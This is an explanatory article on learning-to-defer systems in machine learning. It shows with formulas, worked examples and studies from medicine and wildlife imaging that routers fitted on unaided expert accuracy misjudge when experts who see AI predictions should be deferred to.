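# Why deferral policies fitted on unaided expert accuracy fail once AI advice is displayed

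## How a deferral policy uses records of expert decisions

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that deals with systems that divide decisions between a model and a human expert. The model predicts an answer for each case, and a rule called the deferral policy, or router, determines whether to use that answer or send the case to the expert. Researchers have proposed such systems for medical imaging, content moderation and fraud detection. To fit the router, they need to estimate how often the expert is right, and they usually do this using decisions that experts made without seeing AI output.

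ChestLink, for example, is a program from the firm Oxipit that picks out adult chest X-rays with no abnormal findings. According to *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, a product page from Sectra, the imaging company that now owns Oxipit, the software reports and signs off these normal studies without a radiologist read. All other studies go to the radiologists' worklist, where the software displays its findings as overlays and labels on the image. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* describes similar software that can report clearly normal mammograms by itself and leaves every other exam to at least one radiologist.

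Both products pass every case that the model does not classify as clearly normal to an expert. Learning to defer also involves estimating whether the expert would do better than the model on those cases.

### The classifier, the router and the system loss

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer. Earlier work on "rejection learning" had let a model decline to answer, at a fixed penalty for each refusal. Such a model passes on the cases where its confidence is lowest, regardless of how well the expert would do on them. *Predict Responsibly* replaced the fixed penalty with the expert's loss on the case, and showed that the two approaches coincide if that loss is the same on every case, which is rarely true of people. Its example is a skin-cancer model that does badly on non-pigmented melanoma, paired with a doctor who does even worse. Learning to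 defer leaves these cases with the model, whereas rejection learning sends them to the doctor.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the framework the form that later work builds on. Take a case with features x (the pixels of an X-ray, say), a true label y and an expert's answer e. A classifier h produces the model's answer, h(x). A router r gives r(x) = 0 to keep the case with the model and r(x) = 1 to defer it. The system loss is the error rate of whoever ends up answering:

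L(h, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} · 1{e ≠ y} ]

Here E is the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A fuller version of the loss weights some errors more heavily and adds a penalty for the expert's time.

The best router follows from this loss one case at a time. Write M(x) for model accuracy, the probability that the model is right on a case with features x, and H0(x) for unaided accuracy, the probability that the expert is right on that case with no AI in the workflow. Keeping the case with the model costs 1 − M(x) errors on average, and deferring it costs 1 − H0(x). The router should therefore defer when

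H0(x) ≥ M(x).

The router compares the expert with the model at each x separately, so it can still be right to send a good share of the cases to an expert who is worse than the model overall. The expert may also have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's chart, but the router needs only the expert's success rate among cases where the model's input is x. In the notation of Mozannar and Sontag, that success rate is a function of x alone, which leaves the conditions under which the expert works unspecified. The zero in H0 specifies those conditions.

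### Learning the rule from triples

Developers don't know H0(x) or M(x) in advance, so they estimate the rule from a training set of triples (x, y, e), where x is the case, y is the true label and e is the expert's answer. Finding the classifier and router that together make the fewest errors on these triples is too hard to compute. The error count also changes in jumps, so it can't guide the gradual weight adjustments that train a neural network. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. A surrogate is "consistent" if minimising it exactly, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, gives the same classifier and router as minimising the true loss.

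Mozannar and Sontag built a consistent surrogate by treating deferral as one more label. For a task with K classes the network has K + 1 outputs, which a softmax function turns into positive shares that add up to one: p_1 to p_K for the classes and p_D for deferral. The loss on a single triple is

−log p_y − 1{e = y} · log p_D

Training on this loss raises the true label's share on every case, but it raises the deferral share only on cases the expert got right.

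To see why this recovers the rule, average the loss over many cases with the same x. Each class k then carries a weight equal to its probability P(y = k | x), deferral carries the weight H0(x), and the weights add up to 1 + H0(x). The loss is lowest when each share equals its weight divided by that total:

p_k = P(y = k | x) / (1 + H0(x)) and p_D = H0(x) / (1 + H0(x))

Because all the shares have the same denominator, the deferral share is at least as large as every class share exactly when H0(x) is at least the probability of the most likely label, which is M(x) for the best classifier. Suppose an X-ray has a 70% chance of showing disease and radiologists read such X-rays correctly 80% of the time. The shares are 0.39 for disease, 0.17 for no disease and 0.44 for deferral, so the system defers.

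The proof applies only to the experts who supplied the triples, under the conditions in which they worked. If they worked without AI, more data brings the router closer to the best rule for experts without AI.

Developers can also train two models, one to predict the label and one to predict whether the expert will be right, and compare their confidences. This method is consistent too, but it tends to need more data. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the two-model method reached 62.33% system accuracy, compared with 70.12% for the joint surrogate.

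### Two thresholds on the model's score

A simpler method for yes-or-no questions works on an already trained model. The model gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a lower and an upper threshold. The model answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and cases in between go to the expert. Madras and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of thresholds, kept the one with the lowest system loss on half of their test data and evaluated it on the other half. The expert's records still matter because the loss on the deferred cases depends on the expert's answers.

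Because the router's only input is the score, it routes two patients with the same score the same way, even if the expert is reliable on one kind of patient and poor on the other. Madras and colleagues had this problem with a simulated decision-maker whose reliability varied by age or sex, and had to switch to a router that also took x as input.

Thresholds still suit medicine, where hospitals often buy locked models that they may not retrain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system built for this situation. Each case in its tuning data records the model's score, the true diagnosis and the clinician's read. CoDoC estimates smooth curves for the distribution of scores when the clinician is right and when the clinician is wrong, and it defers wherever the curves indicate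 that the clinician is the better choice. The smoothing matters when data are scarce, because many pairs of thresholds then fit the tuning set equally well. With large tuning sets, CoDoC and a plain threshold search gave nearly identical results.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, from March 2025, applies a deferral policy that chooses between a model and a radiologist when grading liver scarring. The policy cut the need for radiologist assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

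### Where the expert answers come from

Real expert decisions paired with reliable labels are hard to get, so Madras and colleagues trained a second classifier to simulate the expert and gave it information the model lacked. In their data on criminal defendants, this was whether the person later reoffended violently. The simulated expert erred on 24% of cases, compared with 29% for the baseline model.

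Records of expert decisions can also come from annotation sessions. CIFAR-10H contains about fifty crowdworker labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Mozannar and Sontag sampled from those labels to simulate an average annotator, who was right about 95% of the time.

Medical studies tend to use archived expert decisions. For breast screening, Dvijotham and colleagues used mammograms taken at two English centres between 2012 and 2015, with the clinicians' original reads and biopsy-confirmed follow-up over 39 months. For tuberculosis, they used chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, which three radiologists had read independently of the five commercial AI programs in the study. Even when no AI was involved, an archived decision may have been made with advice from another expert. In UK breast screening, two readers assess each case in sequence and the second can see the first reader's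 opinion, so only the first reader's record shows what a radiologist concludes alone.

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, argue that the framework often requires data that organisations do not have. Their example is online payment fraud, where a model handles most purchases and analysts review perhaps 5%. Standard training needs an analyst's answer for every training case, which is far more work than the analysts normally do. It also needs true labels that do not depend on the analysts, but when an analyst declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent.

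A model of the expert's errors can partly make up for missing expert answers. Mozannar and Sontag trained one on the cases that had expert labels and used it to fill in the missing labels. On the crowdworker data, this gave 96.29% system accuracy, compared with 95.09% for the two-model method. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) extends this idea by generating synthetic labels for each expert from a small number of past decisions, only 20 in the most extreme test.

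Leitão and colleagues object that filling in works only when the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. Logs from a running deferral system break this condition because the analysts saw only the cases on which the model had low confidence, so a company cannot simply retrain its router on its own logs. These logs are also the natural place to find answers from experts who saw AI output. Because the standard method works poorly on them, developers have a reason to go back to archives and annotation sessions, where the experts usually worked unaided.

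### Scoring a policy without running it

Most evaluations of deferral policies are retrospective simulations. The researcher applies the policy to cases that the model and the expert have already answered separately, then scores the model's answer on the cases the policy keeps and the expert's recorded answer on those it defers. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, by Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, retrospectively assessed a referral scheme for mammograms in which the algorithm decided the cases where it was certain and a radiologist decided the rest. This approach is cheap, puts no patient at risk, and lets a researcher compare many policies on the same data.

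In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) tested a deferral policy using recorded physician ratings for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung condition that doctors diagnose partly from chest X-rays. Nine physicians had each rated between 123 and 414 X-rays, from a set of 414 taken from 115 patients, on a scale from 1 (certainly not ARDS) to 8 (certainly ARDS). The researchers calibrated the model's output so that, for example, about 70% of the X-rays it rated 70% likely to show ARDS did show it. They then mapped the output to the physicians' scale. Where the model scored from 3.5 up to 5.5, they replaced its answer with the physician's recorded one. They used the majority view of the other physicians as the correct diagnosis, so that it was independent of the physician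 being tested.

The policy deferred 20.8% of the X-rays to physicians. The combined system was right on 86.9% of all the X-rays, compared with 84.7% for the model alone and 80.8% for the physicians alone. All of the gain over the model comes from the deferred X-rays, because the system uses the model's answer on the rest. On the deferred X-rays, the physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the model 59.6%. That 10.2-point difference on 20.8% of the cases adds 2.1 points to overall accuracy, which nearly matches the reported gain.

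The argument for deferring depends on the physicians' accuracy on about a fifth of the X-rays. The estimate of that accuracy is not very precise (95% confidence interval, 62.3% to 76.7%), and it describes physicians who had no access to the model. Deferring would lower accuracy if physicians in a working system were right on fewer than 59.6% of these X-rays. Farzaneh and colleagues call their evaluation hypothetical and acknowledge that they did not test physicians after showing them the AI's prediction.

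### What the expert sees in use

A working system has to deliver the deferred case to someone, and its designers must choose what comes with it. That choice is the display regime. There are four main options:

- Nothing from the AI. In the design of Dvijotham and colleagues, a deferred image goes through the standard clinical workflow without the diagnostic AI.
- A deferral notice only, meaning a message that the AI has passed the case on or withheld its prediction.
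- The prediction, as a label or as marks on the image. ChestLink's overlays belong here.
- The prediction with a score that indicates how confident the model is. In the fraud example of Leitão and colleagues, analysts see the model's score and weigh it with other evidence.

How developers train the classifier limits this choice. Training it jointly with the router lets it specialise in the cases it keeps, and Leitão and colleagues point out that its output on deferred cases may then be useless as advice. They suggest training the classifier on all cases first, then fitting the router.

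The standard method uses H0(x) in the deferral rule under every display regime. This assumes that an expert who receives a case with features x will be right as often as the experts in the records were on such cases. The assumption is most plausible when the expert sees nothing from the AI. In the other regimes, the display can change the expert's answer, and therefore the accuracy that the router should compare with M(x).

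Researchers have begun to relax the assumption that expert behaviour is fixed, mostly for reasons other than AI advice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) notes that most existing systems make this assumption. It cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's router takes the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers as an extra input, so H0 can change over the day, but the model does not include what the expert sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose which information the expert receives.

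Dvijotham and colleagues list as a limitation of CoDoC that their results assume the clinician and the model interpret each case independently. They add that clinicians in many settings use diagnostic AI as an assistive tool, and that only prospective research could establish CoDoC's effect in those settings.

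## How displayed advice changes the comparison the policy makes

When the system displays its predictions, some experts adopt a correct answer they would have missed, and others adopt an error they would have avoided. The standard rule, which defers when H0(x) ≥ M(x), leaves out both effects. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) observe in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* that many theoretical models still treat human answers as independent of how the system presents its advice.

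### Four shares of the deferred cases

Take all the cases with the same features x, and compare the model's answer on each with the answer the expert would have given alone. The cases divide into four shares, which add up to 1:

- a, where the expert and the model are both right
- b, where only the expert is right
- c, where only the model is right
- d, where both are wrong

Unaided accuracy, H0, is a + b, and model accuracy, M, is a + c. H0 − M is therefore b − c, so the standard rule defers when b is at least c.

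Two rates describe how the expert responds to the display. The helpful switching rate, α, is how often an expert who would have been wrong adopts the model's correct answer. The harmful switching rate, β, is how often an expert who would have been right adopts the model's wrong answer. Aided accuracy is then

H1 = a + b(1 − β) + cα.

The expert keeps all of a, loses a fraction β of b and gains a fraction α of c.

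Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a formula of the same form, calling α the "hit rate" and β the "false alarm rate". Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, call α "relative AI-reliance" and 1 − β "relative self-reliance". They compute both only from cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, because when the two agree nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Some published reliance figures therefore do not fit the formula. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, reports how often people adhered to correct advice and overrode wrong advice, but adherence can include people who would have given the same answer anyway.

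Berger and colleagues assume that human and AI errors are independent, which makes a equal to H0 × M. With H0 at 75% and M at 60%, b would be 30% and c would be 15%. If the expert and the model tend to fail on the same cases, b might be 25% and c 10%. In both scenarios b exceeds c by 15 points, but in the second there are fewer disagreements where the displayed advice could change the expert's answer, so H0 and M alone do not determine H1. A developer can measure the four shares by running the model on archived cases that already have expert answers and true labels. If the experts worked unaided, the archive contains no information about α or β.

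### What the formula simplifies

The formula assumes that experts who agree with the model never change their answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where agreement would matter. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is only 6.5%. If both do, and their evidence is independent, it is 83.1%. A doctor who treats only likely cases would not treat the patient based on their own flag, but would after seeing that the AI had flagged the patient too.

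It also has no term for improvement within d. In a yes-or-no task, an expert and a model that are both wrong have given the same answer. With three or more options, they can give different wrong answers, and the disagreement may lead the expert to look again and find the right one.

Another assumption concerns when experts form their own answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) states as a premise that people can make their own prediction about each case and that they consult the AI before deciding. In many workflows, experts read the advice first and then decide how hard to look at the case. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies advice that arrives before a person gathers costly information. An earlier model had found that machine predictions never lower decision quality in a simple two-option setting, but the 2026 paper shows that they can in more general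 problems. The switching rates can still describe this situation because they are defined by what the expert would have answered alone. But rates measured by asking for an answer before revealing the advice may not apply when the advice comes first.

Finally, α and β are single numbers here. In practice they could differ between experts, and between predictions displayed with 55% confidence and those displayed with 95%.

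### Whether advice helps on the cases a policy defers

Subtracting unaided accuracy from aided accuracy gives

H1 − H0 = cα − bβ.

Advice therefore raises the expert's accuracy only if cα is larger than bβ. A deferral policy makes this condition hard to meet because it selects cases where b is larger than c, so advice has more correct answers to overturn than wrong ones to fix. Displaying advice on these cases helps only if experts adopt correct predictions at more than b/c times the rate at which they adopt incorrect ones.

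Evidence that advice helps on average therefore doesn't show that it helps on deferred cases. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, covering tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. Only the AI was right on 21% of cases and only the human on 13%. People adopted correct advice 34% of the time and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.20, the formula gives an accuracy gain of about 4.5 percentage points. If the same people received cases where only the human was right 25% of the time (b) and only the AI 10% (c), and their switching rates stayed the same, the advice would lower their accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

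Berger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own model. They distinguish between a person's general tendency to take advice and their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice (roughly, the gap between α and β). Taking more advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate.

### Whether deferring is still right

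A display can lower the expert's accuracy without making deferral a mistake, since the alternative is the model's answer. The router needs the difference between aided accuracy and model accuracy:

H1 − M = b(1 − β) − c(1 − α)

Start with experts who switch equally often whether the model is right or wrong, so that α and β both equal some rate s. The difference becomes

H1 − M = (1 − s)(H0 − M).

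The gain from deferring shrinks but keeps its sign as long as s is below 1. A router fitted on unaided accuracy then still routes every case correctly, even though it overestimates the benefit of deferring. At s = 1, the expert always copies the model, so deferring doesn't affect accuracy.

A fee for each consultation changes this result. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the condition for paying it: the expert must reduce the expected loss by more than the fee. If the fee is f, measured in units of accuracy, deferring to an aided expert is worthwhile only when

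H0 − M > f / (1 − s).

Suppose the fee is worth 3 points of accuracy and experts switch to the model's answer in half of all disagreements. Deferring then helps only if unaided expert accuracy exceeds model accuracy by more than 6 points. A router that ignores the display would defer a case with a 5-point advantage, for an expected gain of 2 points after the fee. With the advice displayed, the advantage would be only 2.5 points, so deferring would lose half a point after the fee.

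When the two rates differ, and leaving the fee aside, deferring is right only if

b/c > (1 − α)/(1 − β).

The standard rule compares b/c with 1. If experts adopt correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, the right-hand side falls below 1, and deferring is worthwhile even in some cases where the unaided expert is less accurate than the model. If they adopt incorrect predictions more often, the right-hand side rises above 1, and fewer cases are worth deferring.

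For example, take 100 cases with the same features, where a = 50, b = 25, c = 10 and d = 15. The unaided expert is right on 75 and the model on 60, so the standard router defers to the expert. Let α be 0.4.

| Harmful switching rate, β | Correct answers with advice | Change from unaided (75) | Better choice, with advice on display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.5 | +1.5 | Defer |
| 0.4 | 69 | −6 | Defer |
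| 0.6 | 64 | −11 | Defer |
| 0.8 | 59 | −16 | Keep with the model |

The better choice changes at β = 0.76. Above that rate, showing the prediction turns a 15-point advantage for the expert into a disadvantage.

The standard router can also keep cases it should defer. Let a = 50, b = 10, c = 15 and d = 25, so that the unaided expert is right on 60 cases and the model on 65. An expert with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 would be right on 68 after seeing the model's prediction, but the router never sends these cases to the expert.

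### Why more unaided data does not correct the rule

Suppose a router's estimate of H0 is perfectly calibrated, so that unaided experts are right on 75% of the cases it rates at 75%. Once the experts see the model's predictions, they answer differently, and the estimate no longer matches their accuracy. In the example with β = 0.6, the router still rates these cases at 75%, but the experts are right on 64% of them.

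The error in the estimate is bβ − cα, which varies between kinds of case, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate does not correct it. The estimate is too low where displaying the advice helps the expert.

Collecting more unaided answers and using a consistent surrogate loss don't fix this error, because they only bring the router closer to the best rule for unaided experts. With the Mozannar–Sontag loss, and assuming the model always picks the most likely label, the ideal network in the example gives a share of 0.43 to deferral and 0.34 to that label, so it defers. If the training answers came from experts who saw the prediction, with β at 0.8, the shares would be 0.371 for deferral and 0.377 for the label, and the system would keep the case. Only the expert answers differ between the two calculations, which use the same cases, labels, network and loss.

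Gao and colleagues compare the problem to performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. When a deferral system shows its advice, the model's output affects how accurate the expert is.

### Errors in the estimate and errors in routing

The gap between H0 and H1 is an estimation error. It causes a routing error only if H0 and H1 fall on opposite sides of M (or of M plus the fee, where there is one). In the table, β = 0.6 produces an 11-point estimation error but no routing error, because the aided expert still beats the model by 4 points. With β = 0.8, the estimation error is 16 points and the policy wrongly sends the case to the expert, which lowers accuracy by 1 point, the distance between H1 and M.

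Estimation errors still matter in a retrospective simulation. If a policy defers 20% of cases and its estimate of expert accuracy on them is 11 points too high, the simulation overstates the whole system's accuracy by 2.2 points. In the chest X-ray study by Farzaneh and colleagues, deferring to unaided physicians added about 2 points to overall accuracy. If physicians who saw the AI's prediction switched to its answer in half of all disagreements, regardless of who was right, deferring would still be the right choice on average, but it would add about 1 point.

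Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, work out how good a router's estimate has to be to avoid routing errors. They define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. An estimate is calibrated if, within each group, it equals the average for that group. The groups can be very coarse. A router that rates the expert at 70% on every X-ray is calibrated if the expert is right on 70% of all X-rays, even if the expert is much more accurate on some X-rays than on others.

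By their main theorem on deferral, a router whose estimate is calibrated within its groups makes the fewest possible errors if and only if no group mixes cases where the human is better with cases where the model is better. The estimate can ignore any other variation within a group. But suppose the expert is right 90% of the time on half of a group's cases and 50% of the time on the other half, while the model is right 60% of the time on both. The expert averages 70%, so the router defers the whole group to the expert and achieves 70%. Deferring only the first half would achieve 75%.

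This requirement becomes more demanding as the expert becomes more skilled. If an expert distinguishes many kinds of case, their accuracy may cross the model's many times, and the router has to locate each crossing. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a router that captured all of this might make the human's involvement unnecessary. They also recommend giving the router the model's output alongside x. The router compares the expert's accuracy with the model's confidence, so it needs groups that separate cases where that confidence differs. Madras and colleagues included the model's output in the original learning-to-defer system, but most later implementations have not.

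The router also lacks information that only the expert has, such as a patient's history, and this limits how well it can perform. For each image, it can use only the doctor's average accuracy over all the histories that go with that image. It therefore falls short of an ideal router whenever the doctor would be more accurate than the model with some of those histories and less accurate with others.

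Nalisnick and colleagues take the human's accuracy as given and treat AI assistance as a separate workflow from deferral. A system that defers a case and displays its prediction combines the two. The theorem does not depend on how the human arrives at an answer, so it still applies if aided accuracy (H1) replaces unaided accuracy (H0). The router then has to find where H1 crosses the model's accuracy. The model's output also determines what the expert sees, which is a second reason to give that output to the router.

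Dividing cases into finer groups does not solve the problem if all the records come from experts working unaided. A missing patient history varies from case to case in the training data, so the router can at least learn the correct average. The display appears on every deferred case in use but in none of the training records, so the router cannot learn even the correct average from them.

### The corrected rule

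If the organisation has already fixed what the expert will see, the router should defer when

H1(x) − f > M(x),

where H1 is the expert's accuracy under that display regime. Estimating H1 takes data or assumptions that the standard method does not need, such as records from experts who worked with the AI's score on display.

Where the system can choose whether to show its prediction, it has three options for each case and should take the one with the highest value:

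- the model alone, worth M(x)
- the expert unaided, worth H0(x) − f
- the expert aided, worth H1(x) − f

With no fee, showing the prediction beats using the model alone when b/c is above (1 − α)/(1 − β), and it beats leaving the expert unaided when b/c is below α/β. Both conditions can hold only if α is greater than β, so showing the prediction is never the best option if experts adopt wrong predictions at least as often as correct ones. With the pooled rates from Berger and colleagues, the aided expert is best when b/c is between about 0.8 and 1.7. Below that range the model should answer, and above it the expert should answer without seeing the prediction.

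In the worked example with β = 0.6, a router that must display its prediction should defer, and the expert then gets 64 cases right. A system that could withhold the prediction would get 75 right if withholding it restored the expert's unaided accuracy. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this assumption with clinicians and found that it did not fully hold. If the expert receives a deferral notice, the value of withholding is the expert's accuracy with that notice, which may differ from H0.

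Gao and colleagues applied a three-way choice to Collab-CXR, a dataset in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. They used 159 radiologists' readings of 324 images and tested their router on 65 of those images for two findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. They scored each reading as 1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the correct answer. They compared the router with the single option that did best on the training images.

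When consulting a radiologist carried no penalty, that single option was the aided radiologist. The router scored 0.795 on airspace opacity and 0.768 on heart and central chest abnormalities, compared with 0.771 and 0.743 for the aided radiologist. With a penalty of 0.02 per consultation, the router still sent 53.8% of the airspace opacity readings to a radiologist, but 1.5% of the heart and central chest readings. With a penalty of 0.10, it used the AI for every reading. The router adapted to each penalty without retraining.

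About half of this gain would have come without case-by-case routing, from using the AI alone for heart and central chest abnormalities, where it also scored 0.768, and an aided radiologist for the other finding. The test set is small, but the best option still differed between two findings on the same images, which a rule with one fixed workflow cannot allow for.

Amin and colleagues offer a theoretical account of when each option wins. For a broad class of losses that includes squared error, they show that

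gain from assistance = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it.

The first term is the improvement a perfectly rational expert would get from information the AI adds to what the expert already knows. The second is the loss from using that information imperfectly. The paper focuses on correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's recommendation as independent evidence when it partly rests on evidence the expert has already considered. For example, a radiologist who sees a shadow and becomes more confident because the AI flagged it too has counted the same evidence twice.

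In this model, the best option depends on how much of the AI's evidence the expert already has. If the overlap is low, the aided expert does best until the AI is good enough to work alone. If the overlap is intermediate, a weak AI makes the expert worse, so the system should withhold its advice. The system should show the advice of a stronger AI and let an even stronger one decide alone. If the overlap is high, showing the advice is never best, and as the AI improves, the best option switches directly from the unaided expert to the AI alone. A more accurate AI therefore does not always make displaying its advice more useful.

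Statistical methods can also double count. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a method that merges a model's probabilities with a person's answer and assumes the two are independent given the true label. They used 28,997 classifications of photographs made by 145 participants, and varied how well calibrated the model was. The best-calibrated model never gave the best combined predictions. Better calibration did improve the combined predictions in a simulation where the person relied only on information the model lacked.

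Some systems have more than three options. Montreuil and colleagues let the router choose the expert as well as the advice. Berger and colleagues propose a workflow in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In simulations built from recorded answers in ten datasets, this was always more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. It needed a second person on 22% to 49% of cases, so its value depends heavily on the fee. Neither person sees the AI's answer, so unaided records are the right data for estimating their accuracy.

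## What a displayed prediction does to answers on deferred cases

The formula for aided accuracy needs the helpful and harmful switching rates, which unaided records do not contain. Bondi, Koster and colleagues ran the first direct test on deferred cases in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021). They built a deferral policy and asked people to label images it had deferred, varying the AI message shown on the screen.

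### The camera-trap experiment

The images came from Snapshot Serengeti, a conservation project that photographs wildlife with motion-triggered cameras. Wind and heat also trigger the cameras, so about seven in ten images contain no animal. Participants judged whether an animal was present, which is hard when the animal is camouflaged, far away or partly out of the frame.

The policy applied two thresholds to the score that an ensemble of models gave each image. The researchers chose the thresholds using volunteers' existing labels. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of images and the ensemble on 97.2%. The chosen thresholds deferred about 1% of images, which the researchers estimated would cut monthly review work from 302 hours to about 3.

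On a test set of about 150,000 images, the model was right on 97.8% of the images the policy left to it and 57.7% of the 1,297 the policy deferred. People working with such a system therefore see the model's predictions only on the images it is least accurate on.

The experiment used 80 of the deferred images, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. Each of 198 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, labelled all 80, with 20 under each of four displays: nothing from the AI, the deferral notice only, the prediction only, or both. The researchers assigned images to displays at random and did not tell participants that the policy had deferred every image.

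| | No deferral notice | Deferral notice |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction displayed | about 56.5% | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues report the figures in the top row, and those in the bottom row follow from their averages. Accuracy averaged 57.8% with the prediction displayed and 60.2% without it, whereas the notice raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%. The researchers suggest that participants took the notice as a sign that an image was difficult and so concentrated harder. They did not record how long participants spent on each image, so this explanation is untested.

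A router built on an assumed accuracy of 58.4% would overestimate accuracy by about 2 points for people who saw only the prediction and underestimate it by 3.5 points for people who saw only the notice. Deferring to people would still be the better choice on average, because participants were more accurate than the model (50%) under all four displays.

### Why wrong predictions had the larger effect

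Seeing only the model's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model got right, compared with seeing no AI output. On images the model got wrong, it lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

Bondi and colleagues explain this by people and the model tending to fail on the same images, rather than by wrong predictions being more persuasive. Without the prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. A correct prediction could therefore improve only 33.7% of answers, while an incorrect one could spoil 50.5%.

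Dividing each change by the share of answers it could affect gives a net helpful switching rate of about 0.15 (5.1 out of 33.7) and a net harmful switching rate of about 0.17 (8.7 out of 50.5). These are rough estimates from the reported means, and they are net rates because some people may have moved away from the prediction. Using the paper's image-averaged figures for how often participants agreed with predictions they had not seen would give 0.17 and 0.16 instead. The two rates were close, and the data do not show which was larger.

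Even if participants switch to the model's answer at nearly the same rate whether it is right or wrong, accuracy falls when they have more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Per 100 test images, only the participant was right on about 25 and only the model on about 17. If both switching rates had been exactly 0.16, accuracy would have fallen by 1.3 points, most of the observed 1.8-point drop.

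The balanced test set overstates this loss of accuracy. If the same changes applied to all the deferred images, on which the model was right 57.7% of the time, displaying the prediction would lower accuracy by only 0.7 points. That would still reduce deferral's advantage over the model from 1.9 points to 1.2, so a modest fee for human review could make deferral not worthwhile.

Displaying the prediction would no longer lower accuracy if the model were right on at least about 63% of the images. But the model would then be more accurate than the unaided participants, who were right on about 60.5%, so a policy that compared the two would no longer defer.

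### How far the result applies

The participants were members of the public, but two domain experts who worked with the Serengeti data also completed the survey. The notice improved both experts' accuracy, although the prediction and the notice interacted somewhat differently for them than for the public. Two people are too few to show how experts generally respond, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to hold across datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

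The display with no messages was also not quite an unaided condition, because participants had read about the AI and practised with it, and they saw its predictions on other images in the same session. The model was right on nine of the ten practice images but only half of the test images, so participants may have learned during practice to trust it too much. A real deferral system could create the same problem if its users know the model's overall accuracy but see its predictions only on deferred cases.

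A pilot study in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) found the opposite effect with a system that defers cases to people along with guidance from a large language model. Every participant was more accurate with the guidance, and guided participants were more accurate on average than both unguided participants and the model. When they disagreed with the model, the guidance helped them reach the right answer even when the model was wrong. Displaying advice on deferred cases can therefore help if people can tell good advice from bad.

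The mix of deferred cases can also affect accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, of which 3.21% belonged to the rarer class. When set to defer about a tenth of all cases, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the cases in that class.

The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images that a router had deferred. People who saw mostly one class were less accurate on that class than people who saw a more balanced set, whichever class it was. Exploratory analysis suggested that people with unbalanced sets had expected a more even mix and doubted their own judgment when the same answer kept coming up. Bondi and colleagues used equal numbers of images with and without animals, so their experiment could not detect this effect.

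### Professionals with right and wrong advice

Studies of professionals mostly use cases that no deferral policy has selected, and on those cases displaying a prediction often raises average accuracy. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists assess 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. To predict the effect on deferred cases, a developer needs separate results for right and wrong advice.

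In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists assessed videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, with and without AI. In 240 pairs of readings, their unaided answer was wrong and the AI was right, and they corrected 86 of those answers, a helpful switching rate of 0.36. In another 70 pairs, their unaided answer was right and the AI was wrong, and they changed 20 of those answers to wrong ones, a harmful switching rate of 0.29.

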